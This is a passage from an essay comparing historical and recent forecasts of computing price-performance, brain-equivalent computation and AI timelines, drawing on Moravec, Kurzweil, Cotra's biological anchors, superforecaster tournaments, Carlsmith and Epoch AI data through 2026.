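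The remaining firms can afford the plants because demand has grown so much, most recently for AI chips. But if the price of a plant keeps doubling every six and a half years, as it has since 1996, one plant will cost about $320 billion in 2050. The market would have to grow roughly as fast to keep the cost per chip from rising.

Smaller transistors are also no longer reliably cheaper. Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, estimated that TSMC charged about $9,300 for a silicon wafer made with its 7-nanometre process and $17,000 for one made with its 5-nanometre process. The newer process fitted about 80 per cent more transistors into the same area, so each transistor cost about the same, though it was faster and more efficient. In the years of rapid progress before 2005, a new process also made each transistor much cheaper.

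Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost of computing as hardware gets cheaper. Nvidia's RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts. Running it continuously at that power for four years at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $1,580, nearly as much as its $1,600 launch price. If Nvidia halved the price without changing the card, computing power per dollar would double by the usual measure, but the total cost of buying the card and running it for four years would fall by only a quarter. For the far more expensive H100, four years of electricity adds only about 8 per cent to the price. Manufacturing costs and Nvidia's profit margin therefore affect the price of data-centre computing more than electricity does, though a data centre still needs a large enough grid connection.

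### Five paths to 2050

The RTX 4090 gave about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for each $1,000 in 2023. AMD's RX 9070 XT raised this to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ in 2025. The table extends both figures to 2050 and shows the energy available for each operation if $1,000 buys a 1,000-watt machine. This is generous, since few home computers draw that much power.

| Growth | Operations per second per $1,000 in 2050, from the 2023 card | From the 2025 card | Energy per operation, in joules | Human brains per $1,000, at 2 × 10¹⁶ each |
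|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 13 years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 33 |
| Doubling every 1.7 years | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 870 |
| Doubling every year | 6 × 10²² | 2 × 10²² | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 million |
| Kurzweil's formula | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 20 billion |

The energy and brain columns use the 2025 card, except in the last row, where the formula gives the value for 2050 directly. Updating the base makes little difference to the slower paths.

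On the slowest path, conventional silicon would stay below its energy-efficiency limit. A doubling every 2.5 years would take a 1,000-watt machine almost exactly to the ceiling that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated. A doubling every 1.7 years, the latest rate for AI chips, would take it to about 30 times that ceiling. Buyers could still get that much hardware for $1,000 if manufacturing became cheap enough, but it would draw about 30 kilowatts. Electricity would cost about $3 an hour, so two weeks of continuous use would cost more than the machine.

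Doubling every year, the pace Moravec saw in the 1990s, leaves only about 16 times the energy needed to erase one bit. That is below the level the reader of the essay considered realistic. Moravec's forecast did not depend on this pace lasting beyond the 2020s.

Kurzweil's formula implies that each operation in 2050 would use 2.4 × 10⁻²⁴ joules, about 1/1,200 of the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A machine that erased just one bit per operation would need at least 1.2 million watts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, nine hours of electricity would cost more than the $1,000 machine. With the reader's allowance for thermal noise, the machine would need about 170 million watts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

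A 1,000-watt machine on Kurzweil's curve would reach the limit for one erasure per operation in 2043, and the reader's more realistic figure around the end of 2037. Both dates come before Kurzweil's 2049 milestone for matching all human brains.

Critics compared the growth of computing with that of rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grew exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answered that technology draws on human ingenuity and its own growing store of tools, which don't run out in the same way. He accepted that matter and energy set a limit, but according to his models computing would not approach it this century.

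He is right about one physical limit. The Margolus–Levitin theorem says that a system with energy E takes at least h ÷ 4E to change from one distinct quantum state to another, where h is Planck's constant. A system needs less than a tenth of a microjoule to make 4 × 10²⁶ changes per second, so this limit leaves room for much faster computers. The obstacle is the heat that ordinary computers produce when they discard information.

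Cooling the machine would not reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvins, erasing a bit releases a hundredth as much heat as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to room temperature.

The remaining way to avoid Landauer's limit is reversible computing, which Kurzweil discussed in *The Singularity Is Near*. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't erase bits and the limit does not apply. But as the reader of the essay noted, a reversible program needs more operations and more circuitry, and both cost money. The circuits must also run slowly to lose little energy, so a fast machine needs many more of them. Kurzweil's 2049 forecast therefore depends on engineers developing a very different kind of computer, and manufacturers making its circuits almost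 free, within about twenty years.

Without that change, $1,000 would not buy the computing power of all human brains until much later. Starting from the 2025 card, the date would be around 2090 if the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 1.7 years, around 2120 if it doubles every 2.5 years, and in the 2170s if it grows tenfold every 13 years. Even these dates ignore the limits on energy.

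### Newer forecasts of the price of computation

More recent forecasters have expected much slower growth than Kurzweil did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast hardware prices as part of a model of when AI developers could afford enough computing to train transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's figures with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, the tournament collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters answered the question on the price of computation in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

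Both forecasts can be expressed as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) one dollar buys, rather than as a speed. The last column extends each forecast to 2050 at its stated halving time.

| Forecast | FLOP per dollar at the start | Halving time of the price, in years | FLOP per dollar in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 2.5 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Cotra, revised 2022 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 2.5 | 4 × 10²¹ |
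| Superforecasters, median | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.1 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Superforecasters, cheapest end of range | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 | 2.6 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Superforecasters, dearest end of range | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 7.5 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The range runs from the superforecasters' 5th percentile to their 95th, a 90 per cent confidence interval. If prices fell steadily between the median forecasts for 2024 and 2050, a dollar would buy about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2030, though this is an interpolation, not the group's own forecast.

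Cotra raised her starting point almost tenfold in 2022 for three reasons. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times better value than the older chip she had used. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed. Programs had also gone from using about a third of a chip's peak speed to about half. Multiplying these corrections gives a factor between 6 and 13.5. All three corrected the level of prices around 2020, so they moved the whole line up without changing how fast she expected prices to fall.

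Cotra expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from adapting chips to neural networks. Keeping data closer to where the arithmetic is done would contribute a factor of three, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers a factor of two. For further gains, she relied on unforeseen improvements and on technologies such as optical computing. She considered her hardware forecast reasonably plausible to about 2040 and increasingly doubtful after that.

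Cotra's model also caps progress at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which her revised projection reaches around 2070. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Even if the hardware were free, reaching the cap would require using at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, about one-fiftieth of the estimated minimum for conventional silicon at 8 bits. The later part of her forecast therefore depends on a successor technology too, though that technology would not have to avoid erasing bits.

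The superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was too pessimistic. Hadshar found that a dollar bought more computing in 2023 than the top of their 90 per cent range for 2024, and more than Cotra had forecast for 2025. AMD's RX 7600 graphics card would provide 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar if it ran at full speed for three years, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ at a third of full speed. Both figures exclude the cost of electricity, and both are above the superforecasters' range.

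Much of this error came from bad data about the present. According to one team's summary, five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Many participants had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than buyers could already get. Part of the gap with Cotra comes from different definitions of price. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price at release, while she allowed for bulk discounts.

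The error also makes the tournament's halving time of 4.1 years hard to interpret, because Hadshar inferred it from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. If the 2050 forecast stands and the starting point was too low, the superforecasters expected even slower progress than 4.1 years implies. By the same three-year conversion, their median for 2050 is only 7 to 22 times what the RX 9070 XT provides in ordinary arithmetic, so price-performance would double every six to nine years. But if participants had known the correct price in 2022, they might well have given a higher figure for 2050.

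Those who expected slow progress cited physical limits, scarce materials, a global economic decline and a possible war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Those who expected faster progress pointed to optical, quantum, reversible and three-dimensional computing, much the same successors that Kurzweil and Moravec had listed more than twenty years earlier.

The tournament's other results give some support to extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm. These questions covered only two or three years, and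 many concerned slow-changing things or unlikely events. Over 25 years, a forecaster must also judge whether the trend will run into a limit, and the first 38 answers cannot show who is good at that.

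## What computing power implies for machine intelligence

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from Moravec's 10¹³ operations per second in 1988 to Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Four orders of magnitude are about 13 doublings, so forecasters who use opposite ends of this range but agree on everything else will differ by 13 years if price-performance doubles every year, and by 33 years if it doubles every two and a half. Even with an exact figure for the brain, forecasters could predict only when the hardware would arrive, not when machines would become intelligent. Moravec expected AI to arrive only once that hardware was cheap, but since 2020 AI companies have raised their spending, and so bought far more computing power than falling prices alone would have given them.

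### How much computation equals a brain?

Moravec's figures come from matching the output of the retina, while Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ come from counting signals through synapses.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing power a machine needs to do any mental task a person can do. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

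Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does, which is easier to answer than how much is "equivalent" to a brain. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. No number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge, but you can work out a number that would surely carry the same load, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

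He put most weight on modelling the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling when each of 100 billion neurons fires, at 100 to a million operations a second per neuron, gives the same range.

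Much of the gap between Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power comes from the firing rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second at each of 10¹⁴ connections. At Carlsmith's rates, the same connections carry only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second, which matches Moravec's two figures for the whole brain. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows how many calculations each signal is equivalent to.

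Estimating computing power from what the brain does avoids that problem. In the exchange that Hanson opened in 1998, a reader named Paul Hughes objected that protein structures inside neurons might also compute, which would raise Moravec's figure at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had based his estimate on what the retina does, so it already included every mechanism involved.

That reply works only if Moravec knew everything the retina does. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure of a billion. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because such networks may use far more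 arithmetic than the task requires.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about a billion operations per picture, so classifying ten pictures a second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If matching human performance takes 100 times as much, and the task occupies 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called some of these inputs "very made-up".

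His upper figure is close to a physical limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, an ideal computer that used only Landauer's minimum energy to erase each bit could perform about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. The brain might exceed this limit if it doesn't compute in steps that erase bits the way ordinary chips do.

The table converts the main estimates into dates. It starts from AMD's RX 9070 XT graphics card, which in 2025 provided 6.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for each $1,000, and ignores the energy limits on later hardware.

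| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | $1,000 buys it, doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | by 2020 | by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | by 2020 | by 2020 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2026 | 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2033 | 2037 |
| Bostrom, higher target | 10¹⁷ | 2037 | 2043 |
| Carlsmith, almost certainly enough | 10²¹ | 2060 | 2076 |

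Counting only the card's 32-bit speed would delay each date after 2025 by three doublings, or five to seven and a half years.

Speed is also only one requirement, and memory is another. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to rebuild the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

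Neuroscientists can't yet settle the figure. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. Two neuroscientists, Jonas and Kording, applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. Although they could record and alter anything in it, the methods failed to explain how it processed information. Carlsmith also warned that the way he found his experts probably favoured people who believe in lower figures.

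### Does enough hardware bring intelligence?

IBM's Roadrunner sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, so if Carlsmith's best guess is right, the largest computers have been fast enough to match a brain since then. But no program at the time could have made Roadrunner do a person's job. This supports Kurzweil, who called hardware necessary but not sufficient and expected the software to follow about a decade later.

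Moravec's position was stronger than Kurzweil's and harder to test. He called computing power "the pacing factor for AI", meaning that programs would improve about as fast as researchers' own machines. The Roadrunner supercomputer isn't a counterexample, because its users weren't AI researchers.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, was surprised in 1998 by how much Moravec emphasized speed. The Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would make, but it achieved little. Duch thought the harder problems were how to represent knowledge, time and space. Moravec answered that a mouse can't reach human intelligence, though its brain is only 1,000 times smaller than ours, and that AI researchers' computers had been short of human brainpower by a factor of a hundred million, by his estimate. This is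 a good explanation of why early AI failed, but it doesn't show that a machine with enough computing power would succeed.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written largely as imaginary conversations, in which he invented most of Moravec's lines. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which forecasters can plot
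- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing"

The hardware needed for machine intelligence falls as knowledge improves, while the hardware available grows. The available hardware should eventually meet the requirement, but a forecaster who can project only one of the two can't say when. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is no guide to the requirement, because evolution built it by methods quite unlike engineering.

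Yudkowsky compared computing power with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people see at once that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently, and that people accept predictions based on computing power only because they understand computation less well than energy.

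He was nevertheless confident that a mind could run on less computation than the brain uses. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its tasks in turn, but a slow parallel machine often can't match a fast serial one, because many tasks can't be split into parts that run at the same time.

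Yudkowsky had his imaginary Moravec reply, reasonably, that evolution has no foresight, so once engineers have as much computing power as evolution used, they should be able to arrange it to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that, by the same logic, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

Defenders of brain-based forecasts made a different reply, that the brain gives a rough upper bound on when AI will arrive. If a known method would work with enough computing power, AI should arrive by the time people can afford that much, and sooner if somebody finds a better method. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes the known method works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far beyond the original's level. Language models have since improved well past that point, which so far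 favors the upper-bound argument over his suspicion, although developers changed how they train and run the models as well as making them bigger.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match one human brain in 2023, and he extended the same curve to 2049. Yudkowsky recalled asking him in about 2004 why machines that could think thousands of times faster than people wouldn't break the curve by designing better chips. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the curve on track. But he had fitted the curve to a century of chips and calculators designed by people. If machines take over the research, we can't tell from that data whether progress will follow the curve or overshoot it.

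The philosopher John Searle objected that computers follow instructions without understanding what they mean. His objection is about understanding, so a forecast of when machines will do the work of a person could come true even if he is right.

### From running a brain to training a model

Modern AI developers mostly train the software that Moravec and Kurzweil were waiting for, rather than writing it. They run a neural network on huge numbers of examples and adjust it after each batch. Training a network takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

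Cotra's model of 2020 therefore replaced the speed of a brain with the total computation needed to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked in what year somebody could afford it:

effective training compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The last term accounts for better methods, which let developers reach the same result with less computation. If efficiency doubles, developers can do twice as much with the same chips and money.

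Epoch AI explains that Cotra used six guesses, or "anchors", because nobody knows how much computation such a system would need. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is far larger because it adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Another anchor uses the human genome.

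The other three start from a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power and estimate how much data it would need. They differ in the "effective horizon length", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. Feedback may take seconds for a sentence or years for a business plan. The three versions require about 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ operations.

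Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight, and later training runs suggest she was right not to rely on it. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the lifetime figure. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in a summary by Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the lifetime figure. Even on Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain, Grok 4's training used five times as much computation as a person's first 32 years. Evidently, present methods produce much less learning per operation than a child's brain does, or the brain starts with a great deal that evolution has already provided.

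*Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on the debate, reports that Cotra's model gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate to 2040.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the main error in Cotra's forecast was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected effective training compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms improving by only about 30 per cent a year. A 2025 check by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, estimated that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, as computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient.

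She had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model. It came mainly from image classifiers, which by 2019 could match a 2012 program called AlexNet with 44 times less computing power for training, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a narrow test. But matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find, and progress at the frontier turned out to be much faster.

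If effective compute has to rise by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, as the essay assumes, the error shifts the date by about ten years. The rise takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030.

The outcome partly supports both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Cotra's expectation that progress would be smooth and measurable has held up, and no new kind of AI has overturned it. But the forecast was wrong about the growth of knowledge, one of the quantities Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. Cotra had also entered algorithmic progress as a fixed rate, which made the forecast overconfident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

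### What paid for the computing power

Hanson asked in 1998 whether AI progress follows the power of the typical researcher's computer or that of the largest one available. If it was the largest, he wrote, Moravec needed to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Moravec replied that AI researchers had hardly ever had access to large machines, because nearly all of them were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

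Another reader, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a human-level machine, if only to prove it possible. Moravec thought it would cost hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, an odd interest with little funding until the bomb. He added that computing power grew exponentially with time while money bought "merely linear increases", so he was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

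Twice the money buys only twice the machines, but spending has also grown exponentially. Epoch AI finds that since 2020 the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips' computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so higher spending and cheaper hardware together account for the growth in training compute.

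Epoch AI's dashboard has no figure for algorithms. The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the training computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. It also quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year by Gundlach and colleagues.

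| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth in training compute | Share when algorithms count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 76% | 47% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.49-fold | 0.6 | 24% | 15% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8-fold | 1.5 | – | 39% |

The shares are rounded fractions of the total number of doublings. They are approximate because the hardware figure covers a shorter period than the others and the estimate for algorithms is the least certain. With Crox's lower figure of 3.6-fold growth in computation, the hardware share of that growth would rise from about a quarter to just under a third.

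The trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated has therefore contributed least to the roughly 10,000-fold growth in training compute since 2020. If spending had stayed constant and chips had improved at their recent rate, the same increase would have taken until about 2043. Training Grok 4 on a $1,000 graphics card from 2025 would take more than 24,000 years, even at the card's full 8-bit speed.

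Moravec's factory computer for training robots would have had about 1,000 times the power of a robot's brain, or 10¹⁷ operations per second. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. That is 30,000 times the power of Moravec's factory computer and 150,000 times Kurzweil's figure for a brain. Companies hope to recover the cost from a large number of customers, as Moravec's robot maker would have.

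Rob Kling, who organised a symposium on intelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999, had doubted that such customers existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) reports his complaint that Moravec and Kurzweil ignored the economics of their predictions. He said that companies build machines, and that they wanted robot arms and programs for narrow jobs, while there was very little demand for general intelligence.

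Kling was right that companies would build what they could sell, but the market he described changed once general-purpose language models were good enough to be useful. A data insight in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors are funding some of that spending in the hope of future sales, so it doesn't prove that general intelligence is profitable. Moravec came closer than Kling when he suggested that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and that commercial investment would one day dwarf any government programme, though he expected robots to bring about that investment.

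Spending can't keep growing at this rate until mid-century. After ten years of 3.5-fold annual growth, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $28 trillion, close to the yearly output of the US economy. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is already growing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the largest training runs, so those runs must last longer or take a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI expects the present trends to continue to 2030. Once spending levels off, growth will depend on algorithms and the price of hardware, so the older forecasters' trend would become more important again.

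Better software also gets more work out of existing chips when they run trained models. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fixed number of operations per second therefore did nearly twice as much useful work by the end of that year. No conversion between brains and chips includes this gain.

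### What the systems of 2026 can do

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the systems of 2026 can do most tasks that take a person seconds, and are progressing through tasks that take hours and nearing those that take a full day.

AI models have uneven abilities. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, the highest score of any model at the time. GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Moravec's scale, which ran from insect to lizard to mouse to human, has no obvious place for a system that outdoes most people at mathematics but fails at some ordinary office work.

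People disagree about whether such systems count as human-level. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats artificial general intelligence as still to come, and says most current forecasts place its arrival between the late 2020s and the 2040s.
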